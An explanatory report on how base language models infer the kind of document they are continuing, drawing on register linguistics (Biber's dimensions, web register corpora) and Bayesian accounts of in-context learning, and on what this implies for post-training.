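# How Base Models Infer What Kind of Document They Are In, and What This Means for Post-Training

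## What base models and post-training are

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the program's numerical parameters until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. The result is a base model. In post-training, they adjust the parameters again, usually on far less data, so that the model replies to requests as an assistant would. Researchers call the resulting models tuned, instruct or chat models, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them.

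Pretraining text includes recipes, court judgments, football forums, source code and exam papers, which continue in different ways. A base model therefore predicts better if its predictions depend on who probably wrote the text, for whom, for what purpose, and where and when it appeared. Together, these facts make up the text's document type. Linguists use a narrower term, register, for a variety of language tied to a situation of use. A model infers a document type in the sense that its probabilities shift with clues to these facts, much as a reader's expectations would. This does not imply that the model spells out any reasoning.

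### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers who use language models, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Most are whole words, and perhaps a third are fragments from which the model can assemble rarer words. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the model supplies a probability for each token given all the earlier ones, and pretraining lowers the average of

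−ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole corpus. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token costs 0.69; at one per cent it costs 4.61. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

The corpus is mostly web pages. Dolma, a public corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, holds three trillion tokens, and Barolo reports that 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. The institute's later model family, Olmo 3, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

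This objective does not mark a question as something to answer. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes this to lists of questions in the training data.

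Real outputs show the same thing. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports that the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, was given the prompt "List three causes of World War I." It produced a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013. Larger models do this too. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model some fifty times larger, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then added an executive order and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. OpenAI's staff knew of this behaviour by the time they began selling assistants. In Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go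 on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were text on some random webpage.

### One line in four documents

Suppose the line "What is the capital of Australia?" appears in four places. The continuations below are illustrations, not the output of any particular model.

| Document type | What comes before the line | A plausible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz sheet | "Round 2: Geography", and a question about Peru | "3. Which river runs through Vienna?" |
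| Forum thread | The title "Dumbest thing you ever got wrong at school" | "lol I said Sydney in front of the whole class" |
| English textbook for Italians | "Read the question aloud, then translate it" | "Qual è la capitale dell'Australia?" |
| Chat transcript | A greeting from an AI assistant and an offer of help | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |

All four continuations are good predictions, but only one answers the question. A model with the answer, Canberra, stored in its parameters could produce any of them. The quiz continuation therefore reflects an inference about what kind of document it is, and isn't evidence that the model lacks the answer.

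With the line alone and nothing before it, the model has to spread its probability over all these possibilities and many others. Entropy measures the spread. For next-token probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, in units called nats. Suppose that only four first tokens are possible, one for each row of the table:

- The bare line, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25: H = 1.39 nats.
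- The line inside a chat transcript, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01: H = 0.17 nats.

Low entropy means that the model is confident about what comes next, whether or not it is right.

Some recent base models answer such questions anyway. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics problems with no surrounding text and had another model judge whether each response answered the problem or continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues called it a "nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained them on questions joined to their answers, which would make a bare question a strong sign that an answer follows.

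That suspicion is plausible, because corpora have changed. The Pile, an older public corpus, predates any large supply of conversations with AI assistants, whereas the corpus behind the OLMo 2 models contains them, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out. Some developers also add such material on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 went through 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" between pretraining and post-training. About 6% of these tokens were instructions with responses and about 8% were worked reasoning, included to prepare the model for post-training. Base models from 2020 and 2026 are both next-token predictors, but the newer one has trained on much more text of the kind in the table's chat transcript row.

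### From base model to assistant

A developer can get a base model to act as a rough assistant without changing its parameters. One way is to rephrase the request so that the desired text would naturally follow it. To get an essay, for example, the developer can type a line that introduces one instead of an instruction to write it. Another is to put sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and let the model write the next reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version of this method that used fourteen conversations.

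Post-training makes that behaviour the default. The usual order has three stages, though recipes vary.

**Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on example requests paired with good replies. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers normally apply it only to the reply, so this stage trains the model to predict replies but not requests. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

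**Preference training** uses comparisons in which people, or other models, mark the better of two replies to the same request. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The baseline for this change is the model's own probabilities at the start of the training. Unlike a supervised example, which contains only a reply to imitate, a preference pair also includes one to avoid.

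**Reinforcement learning** in its newer form dispenses with human judgment where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. The model generates many attempts, the checker scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful ones. Developers often hold the model near its starting point by maximising

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀),

where R is the reward for reply y to request x, the KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities q have moved from the original p₀, and β sets the price of moving. With checkable rewards they often drop the penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, and then only the training itself limits how far the model drifts.

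DeepSeek's R1-Zero skipped the supervised stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. By 2026 several developers were training separate models to specialize in different skills, then training a single final model to reproduce their behavior.

All these stages use a fixed format called the chat template. Lambert gives an example derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language. Each turn begins with a special token reserved for that purpose, followed by the name of a role (system, user or assistant), a line break, the message and another special token that closes the turn. For the Australia question, the model would receive a single string: the opening of the system's turn, an instruction from the developer such as to be brief, a closing token, the opening of the user's turn, the question, a closing token, and the opening of the assistant's turn with nothing after it. The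 most probable continuation is an assistant's reply. When the model produces the closing token, the software stops generating and shows the user the reply.

So the tuned model is still continuing a document. The central point of Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation is that models of this kind continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they have had chat training. Base models seem to vary in whether they can use the chat markers before post-training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format, and concluded that the format is a product of post-training. That conclusion is too general, because Liu and colleagues ran the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B inside Qwen's own template, special tokens included, and it still averaged 26.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.2%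 without a template.

### Selecting a document or building something new

Does post-training mainly change which document type and speaker the model infers, or does it also build something that pretraining did not contain?

Post-training would be reweighting if all it did was make the model nearly certain that any text inside the template is a chat transcript with a competent assistant. The model's ways of continuing quizzes, threads, textbooks and such transcripts would not change. The GRAPE tutorial describes instruction tuning in nearly these terms, as stronger conditioning that makes an answer follow a question. Marks and colleagues tend toward a similar view, in which post-training refines one character out of many, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Post-training would build something new if, for instance, it gave the model a method of solving problems that the base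 model would not produce in any practical number of attempts, however cleverly someone set up the document.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) consider what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. They need this limit because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly every string, so without it a base model could already write anything. Post-training that makes behaviour within that range more likely is elicitation, and post-training that extends the range is creation. On their account, the training method alone doesn't determine which of the two has occurred. Supervised fine-tuning can bring in solutions from a stronger model that the student would never have found, while reinforcement learning under a heavy KL penalty may only make a rare good answer common.

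OpenAI was an early supporter of the elicitation view. Its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is weak evidence, because a short training run can teach a new fact and a long one can just refine existing skills. Post-training is also less likely to be so small today, as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute that goes into frontier models. For this reason Lambert, who has promoted what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, now expects the theory to hold mainly for light training recipes.

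The answer matters for predicting what a round of training will do. If training mostly reweights what the model learned in pretraining, the pretraining corpus is a good guide to the result. A small set of examples could change behaviour on subjects far from its own, because the examples point to a kind of document or speaker, and the model picks up the other habits of that kind too. Behaviour that training has suppressed would remain in the model, and a prompt resembling some other document might bring it back. Where training builds something new, the corpus is a poorer guide, and developers have to find out what the model learned from the new data and how broadly it generalizes.

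What a base model can already do also affects which training developers should choose. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, sorts tasks into three cases. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning should make it do so reliably. If it can carry out every step but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward, and training on some worked examples of the combination could be better. If it can't carry out the steps themselves, it needs more basic training first.

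Asking a base model a question and marking its reply is not enough to tell these cases apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a hidden ability can look exactly like an absent one, and fine-tuning may raise the score in both cases. For example, a base model that follows the question about Australia with one about Vienna is marked wrong, even if it could have named Canberra in a different document.

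## How linguists tell kinds of text apart

Biber and Conrad begin *Register, Genre, and Style* by noting that "Ok, see ya later" is an ordinary way to end a conversation but an almost inconceivable way to end a textbook. They ask how the language of the two differs, and why. Linguists have worked on such questions since the 1980s by counting linguistic features in different kinds of text. A base model can use the differences they have measured as clues to what kind of document it is in.

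### Register, genre and style

Biber and Conrad treat register, genre and style as three perspectives on a text, so an analyst can study a single letter or article from all three.

To describe a register, an analyst describes the situation in which people use it, finds the words and structures that are frequent in it, and explains how the situation makes them frequent. Two friends walking to a restaurant together take turns speaking and talk about their own lives, so they often say "I" and "you" and ask questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention personal feelings, so news reports contain few of these words and few questions. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. Biber and Conrad stress that very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Because a register's typical features occur throughout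 a text, a passage from the middle is enough to study them.

Genre concerns the conventional parts of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre marker may occur only once, often at the beginning or end, and is there mostly by convention. Writing to a stranger doesn't require the word "Dear", for example. Two paragraphs taken from the middle of a letter will probably contain none of its genre markers but nearly all of its register features.

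Style, like register, consists of features that occur often in a text, but the features of a style reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than what the situation requires.

Biber and Conrad argue that the situation shapes the language people use in it. They illustrate this with an implausible reverse case, in which a person at a computer feels an urge to produce pronouns and questions and so looks for someone to talk to. But anyone who reads an unlabelled text has to infer the situation from the language, and a base model has to do the same with every document it reads.

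Registers can also be broad or narrow. Academic prose is a register, and so are research articles, medical research articles, and the methods sections of experimental medical research articles. The narrower the register, the more precisely an analyst can describe it. There is no correct level, so there is no single answer to how many kinds of text exist.

Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, found that many computer scientists use "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably. In the 1980s, Biber wrote "genre" for what he now calls "register", and this report uses "register" when describing that earlier work.

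### Biber's six dimensions

If registers differ in the proportions of their linguistic features, telling them apart requires counting those features. The standard method is still the one from Biber's 1988 study, which Biber and Finegan (1989) describe in *Drift and the Evolution of English Style*.

Biber analyzed 481 spoken and written texts of contemporary British English from 23 registers, including conversation, broadcasts, press reports and academic prose. Computer programs counted 67 features in each text. Most were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, passives, questions and relative clauses, and a few concerned vocabulary, such as average word length. He converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words so that he could compare texts of different lengths.

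He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for groups of variables that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions also tend to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns, so those features fall into one group, or factor. Each feature gets a loading on each factor, a number that is near 1 or −1 if the feature follows the factor closely. The sign shows whether the feature rises or falls as the factor rises. The procedure finds the factors automatically, and a linguist then interprets each one by asking what purpose its features could share. Once interpreted, a factor is called a dimension.

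The table draws on the loadings and register averages in the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a teaching resource.

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it | High-scoring and low-scoring registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | Private verbs ("think", "feel"), contractions, "you", present tense | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary | Telephone conversations; official documents |
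| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she", perfect aspect | None used | Romance fiction; broadcasts |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations | Adverbs of time and place | Official documents; broadcasts |
| 4. Overt persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", "if" clauses | None | Professional letters; broadcasts |
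| 5. Abstract or non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "however" | None | Academic prose; telephone conversations |
| 6. Elaboration in real time | "That" clauses, demonstratives | None used | Speeches score high |

The analysis also produced a seventh factor, but researchers usually ignore it because so few features loaded on it, and many drop the sixth as well. The signs of the dimensions need checking when comparing papers, because some papers reverse them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), which uses the dimensions to compare models with human writers, lists the two poles of Dimension 3 the other way round from the loadings. Biber and Finegan deliberately reverse Dimension 1.

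### Working out a score by hand

A text's dimension score combines its rates for the features on that dimension. Biber's own illustration, in *Textual relations in speech and writing* (1988), simply adds up counts: 23 past-tense verbs, 50 third-person pronouns, 10 perfect-aspect verbs and so on. Raw counts would let common features swamp rare ones, however. A text may have nearly two hundred nouns per 1,000 words and only a handful of hedges. So the analyst first standardises each rate:

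z = (rate in this text − average rate in the corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the corpus

A z-score of +1 means the feature is one standard deviation more frequent than average. The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains that standardizing the frequencies this way gives every feature equal weight. The score is then the sum of the z-scores of the features with positive loadings, minus the sum for those with negative loadings.

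Here is part of a Dimension 1 score for a chatty text. The rates, averages and standard deviations are invented round numbers.

| Feature | This text | Average | Standard deviation | z | Loading | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs per 1,000 words | 33 | 18 | 10 | +1.5 | 0.96 | +1.5 |
| Contractions per 1,000 words | 55 | 15 | 20 | +2.0 | 0.90 | +2.0 |
| Nouns per 1,000 words | 145 | 180 | 35 | −1.0 | −0.80 | +1.0 |
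| Letters per word | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.58 | +0.5 |

The sum is 1.5 + 2.0 − (−1.0) − (−0.5) = 5.0. Noun frequency and word length have negative loadings, so using few nouns and short words raises the score.

This sum does not weight features by their loadings. Biber and Finegan use a loading only to decide whether a feature counts (it must reach 0.35 in either direction) and whether to add or subtract its z-score. A feature that qualifies on several dimensions goes into the score for only one of them. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the score as a combination of features using Biber's published weights. Multiplying each z-score by its loading would give 4.33 in this example.

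A complete Dimension 1 score uses 28 features, adding 23 and subtracting 5. If the other 24 were exactly average, the text would still score 5.0, a little above the average for romance fiction. But features are grouped into a dimension because they occur together, so a text with this many contractions probably also uses "you" and "I" often, which would make its full score much higher.

Face-to-face conversation averages about 35, which is an average of 1.25 standard deviations per feature across the 28 features. Academic prose averages about −15, or roughly half a standard deviation per feature. That difference is small, and many texts of other kinds would show it on any one feature. Academic prose is distinctive because nearly all 28 features lower its score.

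### What the scores separate

Biber and Egbert (2024), in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*, report that register accounted for 84.3% of the variance in Dimension 1 scores in the 1988 study. A text's register therefore predicts its score well, but it is harder to infer the register from the score. Press reports and academic prose, for example, both average around −15 on Dimension 1, so other dimensions are needed to separate them. On abstractness, academic prose scores above 5, while press reports score close to zero.

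Personal letters average about 20 on Dimension 1, about the same as spontaneous speeches and far above prepared ones, so the dimension does not simply separate speech from writing. Professional letters average a few points below zero. Both kinds of letter may open with "Dear", a genre marker that identifies the text as a letter, while register features indicate whether it is personal or professional.

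A text's language also reflects when it was written. Biber and Finegan scored 115 essays, letters and works of fiction from the seventeenth century to about 1950. With the signs reversed to match the 1988 study, fiction averaged 1.0 on Dimension 1 in the seventeenth century, −7.2 in the eighteenth, −11.6 in the nineteenth up to 1865, and −6.8 after that. They compare a letter in which Keats sets out his thoughts on Wordsworth and Milton with one in which Virginia Woolf asks a friend a string of questions about Dickens. Century accounted for 57% of the variance in how abstract the fiction was. For essays, the differences between centuries on Dimension 1 were not statistically significant. Some parts of the sample are small, and all the seventeenth-century fiction is by Aphra Behn and John Bunyan, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single average.

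Two of the contrasts also appear well beyond this corpus. Biber and Egbert find an opposition between "oral" and "literate" language in nearly all the later studies of this type, and a narrative dimension in all of them, including studies of Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech. The oral–literate contrast is almost always the strongest factor, even in corpora that contain only writing, and it also appears within single registers. Among research articles, theoretical philosophy is at the oral end, with its pronouns, modal verbs and subordinate clauses, and quantitative physics is at the literate end. These studies share a method and measure many of the same features, which makes similar results more likely but doesn't guarantee that the oral–literate contrast will be the strongest factor.

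Argamon notes that Biber's features describe local matters of word and grammar, not how a whole text is organised. The method therefore measures register and mostly ignores genre markers. It also ignores exact wording, which other linguists have found very informative. Argamon describes a study by Gries, Newman and Shaoul that grouped texts by their sequences of adjacent words, without using register labels. Three-word sequences worked best, and the groups matched quite fine-grained subregisters. A language model has access to both exact wording and grammar.

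### Registers on the open web

Biber's 481 texts came from registers that the corpus builders had chosen in advance, but a web crawl has no preset registers. Early studies of web registers used categories that researchers presumed to be typical, so they missed much of what is online. In 2015 Egbert and colleagues, including Biber, built a corpus to represent the full range of English web registers. The CORE scheme, which grew out of that corpus, now has nine main registers divided into 25 subregisters.

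Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, applied the scheme to a pretraining corpus, the English part of HPLT version 2, to train small models on one register at a time. Their approximate token counts for each register show what such a corpus contains.

| Main register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
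| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion pieces, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive Discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine Translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to-Instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

The types at the top of the table are mostly monologues for the general public. Forums, the type closest to a question-and-answer exchange, make up 11% of the tokens listed. Machine Translation is unusual because it is defined by how the text was produced, not by its purpose. Recognising it can still help a base model predict the text, because machine-translated pages contain errors and phrasings that human authors rarely produce.

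A classifier assigned these labels, and it could give a document one main register, several or none. Researchers call a document with several a hybrid, such as a recipe blog that puts a story about the cook's grandmother above the list of ingredients. Hybrids are common. About 70 billion tokens carried both the How-to-Instructions and the Informational Description labels, compared with the 100 billion listed for How-to-Instructions. Even a document with one label may not be uniform, because registers vary substantially from text to text and sometimes within a text (Gracheva, 2023).

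People also find such documents hard to label. Training a classifier requires definitions precise enough for different people to assign the same labels, and Argamon warns that this agreement is "not always easy to achieve". Disagreement between readers limits how well any classifier can score. If 60% of readers would call a page a review and 40% would call it an advertisement, two readers picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Even the best possible classifier, which would always call the page a review, would match a random reader only 60% of the time.

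Myntti and colleagues describe automatic classification of the unrestricted web as "nearly human-level", which means that software now does about as well as people on a task where people disagree. They used a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual language model. Classifiers of this type can also recognise registers in languages for which they had no labelled examples, which suggests that they rely on more than the vocabulary of one language.

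### How much text the counts need

Nieth and colleagues treat Biber's features as stable in texts of 400 tokens or more, and cut all their samples to about that length. Some features can be measured reliably in much shorter texts than others. If each feature occurred at random at its average rate, a 400-word passage from a text type with 180 nouns per 1,000 words would contain 72 nouns, give or take 8 or 9, an error of about 12%. At 15 contractions per 1,000 words, it would contain 6, give or take 2 or 3, an error of about 41%. A type of relative clause that occurs once per 1,000 words would be missing from two passages in three. A score that sums many features is steadier than most of the individual features because their chance errors partly cancel.

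Longer samples bring a different problem, because texts change as they go on. Milička and colleagues split human-written texts after the first 500 words and scored the two parts separately. The later part averaged 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1, which means it was more informational. This difference is small compared with the gap of about 50 points between conversation and academic prose, but it makes the opening of a text a slightly biased guide to the rest.

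Measuring rates takes texts of these lengths, but recognizing a kind of text can take far fewer words. A reader needs only the four words at the start of this section to rule out a textbook. A base model can't rely on having 400 tokens, because it has to give probabilities for the second token of a document as well as the thousandth.

### What this predicts for a language model

If registers differ mainly in how often they use certain features, a model that infers document type should do so largely by accumulating weak evidence. Suppose a feature appears in six in ten forum sentences and four in ten news sentences. One sentence with the feature favours the forum by 3 to 2. Ten such cues, if independent, would favour it by about 58 to 1. Real cues overlap, so the combined evidence would be weaker, but it would still favour the forum. Expanding one contraction in a forum post should therefore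 barely change a model's predictions, but removing all the contractions, questions and uses of "you" should change them a lot, even if the topic stays the same.

A genre marker, such as a line that reads "Abstract" or "Dear Sir", is rare outside a few kinds of document, so it could change the predictions at once, before there is enough text to measure any proportions. The special tokens of a chat template are an extreme case, because they are pure convention and ordinary text hardly ever contains them. But a marker may apply to only part of a document. A novel can quote a letter, and Biber and Conrad give a joke told during a sermon as an example of a complete text inside another. A good predictor would need to detect where the letter ends and the novel resumes.

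The two sorts of evidence can also conflict, as when a formal salutation introduces a paragraph of slang. Which one a model would follow depends on how often each combination occurred in training, and on how the model weighs one strong early cue against many weak later ones. Linguistic measurement can't determine this.

The linguists' results don't require a model to have a list of document types. Positions on several continuous scales would describe most texts better, including hybrids. Halfway down a recipe blog that mixes instructions with memories of the author's grandmother, a model should give some probability to another instruction and some to another memory, even if it has correctly inferred what kind of document it is in.

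When readers disagree about what kind of text a page is, an uncertain model would predict their labels better than a confident one. For the page that 60% of readers call a review, the best probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which have an entropy of 0.67 nats. An experimenter who asks the model for one label and checks it against a random reader's would still mark the model's best answer wrong 40% of the time.

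## Theory: next-word prediction as inference about a text's source

Probability theory has a rule for weighing a formal salutation against a paragraph of slang. Suppose that every document in a corpus has exactly one type d, such as news report or forum post. Picking a document at random is then the same as picking a type with probability p(d) and picking a text from among those of that type. The pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of this process, and those satisfy

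p(next | text) = Σ over types d of p(next | text, d) · p(d | text).

Here p(d | text) is the probability that the text so far comes from a document of type d, and p(next | text, d) is the probability of the next token given that type. Their product is the probability that the document is of type d and continues with that token. Adding up the products for all the types gives the token's total probability. The formula holds for any way of sorting documents into types, whether or not the corpus includes labels for them. If the types have no sharp boundaries, d can be a position on several continuous scales, and an integral replaces the sum.

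Bayes' rule supplies the second factor: p(d | text) = p(text | d) · p(d) / p(text). Dividing the expression for one type by the expression for another removes p(text) and leaves the odds form:

p(news | text) / p(forum | text) = p(news) / p(forum) × p(text | news) / p(text | forum).

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, before any text has appeared. The second is the likelihood ratio, a product with one term for each token, p(xₜ | earlier tokens, news) / p(xₜ | earlier tokens, forum). Because each term depends on the earlier tokens, the formula doesn't count overlapping cues twice. After four contractions, for example, a fifth is unsurprising in either kind of document, so its ratio is close to 1.

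### Small cues and large ones

Suppose a corpus has nine forum posts for every news report, and each token of a certain text is 1.1 times as likely in a news report as in a forum post.

| Tokens read | Odds of news to forum | Probability of news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 to 3.5 | 22% |
| 23 | about even | 50% |
| 50 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 100 | about 1,500 to 1 | 99.9% |

The mixture's predictions change with the odds. If "said" has a probability of 2% at some point in a news report and 0.2% in a forum post, the mixture gives it 0.4% at the start, 1.1% when the two sources are equally likely, and 1.9% after 50 tokens.

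If the text opens with a news agency's dateline, and that cue is 100 times more likely in news than in other text, the odds of news rise from 1:9 to about 11:1. The dateline shifts the odds as much as about 48 tokens that each favour news by a ratio of 1.1, since ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48. Pervasive register features have ratios like 1.1, while genre markers have ratios like 100. A formal salutation with a ratio of 100 would therefore outweigh 48 tokens of slang that each favoured another type by 1.1, but not a longer passage of such slang.

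Some tokens in real text favor the wrong document type, so how quickly the types can be told apart depends on the average logarithm of the ratio. For news text, this average is the KL divergence between the predictions for news and for forum posts, here 0.095 nats per token. Two types with nearly the same predictions take many tokens to tell apart, but confusing them makes predictions only slightly worse.

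### Hidden concepts in prompts

Prompts are a hard case for this account because few real documents look like them. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts "Polish" as the most probable next word. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

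*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) traces in-context learning to the coherence of ordinary documents. A Wikipedia biography typically goes from name to nationality to occupation, so a model must infer early on that the text is a biography to predict it well. When a prompt lists people's names with their nationalities and ends with Marie Curie's name, the same inference makes a nationality the likely next word.

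In the mathematical model, a hidden concept θ corresponds to the document type. Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at every step, and θ sets the probability of moving from one state to another. A prompt contains n examples of k tokens each, all generated with the same concept, θ*. The last token of each example is its answer, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next example. The prompt ends with a new example that is missing its answer.

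An ideal predictor's answer is again a mixture, this time over concepts. After n examples, the weight of another concept θ relative to θ* is proportional to exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio of θ to θ* per example. If r settles at a negative number for every θ other than θ*, the weights of the other concepts shrink exponentially as n grows, and the mixture's prediction approaches that of θ*.

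The obstacle is the junctions between examples. In a biography "German" hardly ever comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", so the junctions can count as evidence against the right concept. The theorem therefore requires, for every rival θ,

Σ over the k tokens of KL(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter).

The left side is the average evidence for θ* in one example, and the right side contains limits on the misleading evidence at the example's start and at the delimiter. When the condition holds, the prediction approaches the most probable answer under θ* as n grows, and no other predictor would make fewer errors. To illustrate with invented ratios, suppose each token favours the right concept by a factor of 1.1 and each junction favours a rival by a factor of 1.5. Examples then need at least five tokens, because 1.1⁴ is 1.46, which is below 1.5, and 1.1⁵ is 1.61.

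The result also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the pretraining data, that the delimiter is not much more likely under one concept than another, and that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues show that when some rival concepts are too similar to θ* to meet the condition, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

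They tested the idea on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time, a 16-layer transformer 85%, and an LSTM 96%.

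A transformer trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples in its prompt. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of adjacent tokens. The transformers evidently needed training documents that differed from one another but were internally consistent. In-context learning failed again when a transformer trained on the usual five concepts was given prompts from five new ones, which suggests that it was selecting from concepts it had already learned.

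The theory doesn't explain some of the results. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents but accuracies of 81% and 85%, so the loss doesn't fully determine how well a network learns from a prompt. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one version of GINC, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the junctions between examples disrupted the network's predictions. The theorem doesn't rule out such effects because it concerns the limit of many examples, but most real prompts are short. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also cautions that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. It shows that coherent documents can be enough to produce in-context learning, but not how closely web text resembles the documents the theory assumes.

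### Inferring an author's beliefs and goals

The variable d can also stand for the author. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author. If a text begins to list the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor has to predict what else such an author would believe, even if that first belief is rare in the corpus.

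Andreas demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both. Each article consists of ten propositions that its single author believes. He trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles without identifying their authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. The model had learned which propositions occur together in an article, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent.

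A linear classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which may be the best possible. If the two sets don't overlap and each proposition is a single token, an author who believes everything will draw the first five propositions from the same set in one article out of 16. The best guess is then wrong, and such articles make up 2% of the total. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of its output matched that kind.

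For real text, Andreas cites an LSTM that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. One unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit's value made generated reviews positive or negative. For goals, he cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The professor's prompt also included truthful sample answers, so the description of the professor may not explain the whole gain. Andreas thinks these cases cover only small parts of an author's state of mind, and notes that all of them are in English.

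### Averaging or selecting

The mixture formula averages over types. A model could instead pick the most probable type and predict as if that type were certain, which statisticians call model selection. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) compares the two using coin flips. One hypothesis is a fair coin. The other, with a prior probability of 25%, is strict alternation between heads and tails. Each flip that fits the alternation doubles the odds of the second hypothesis.

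| Alternating flips seen | Probability of the alternation hypothesis | Next flip alternates, by averaging | Next flip alternates, by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 63% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 79% | 100% |
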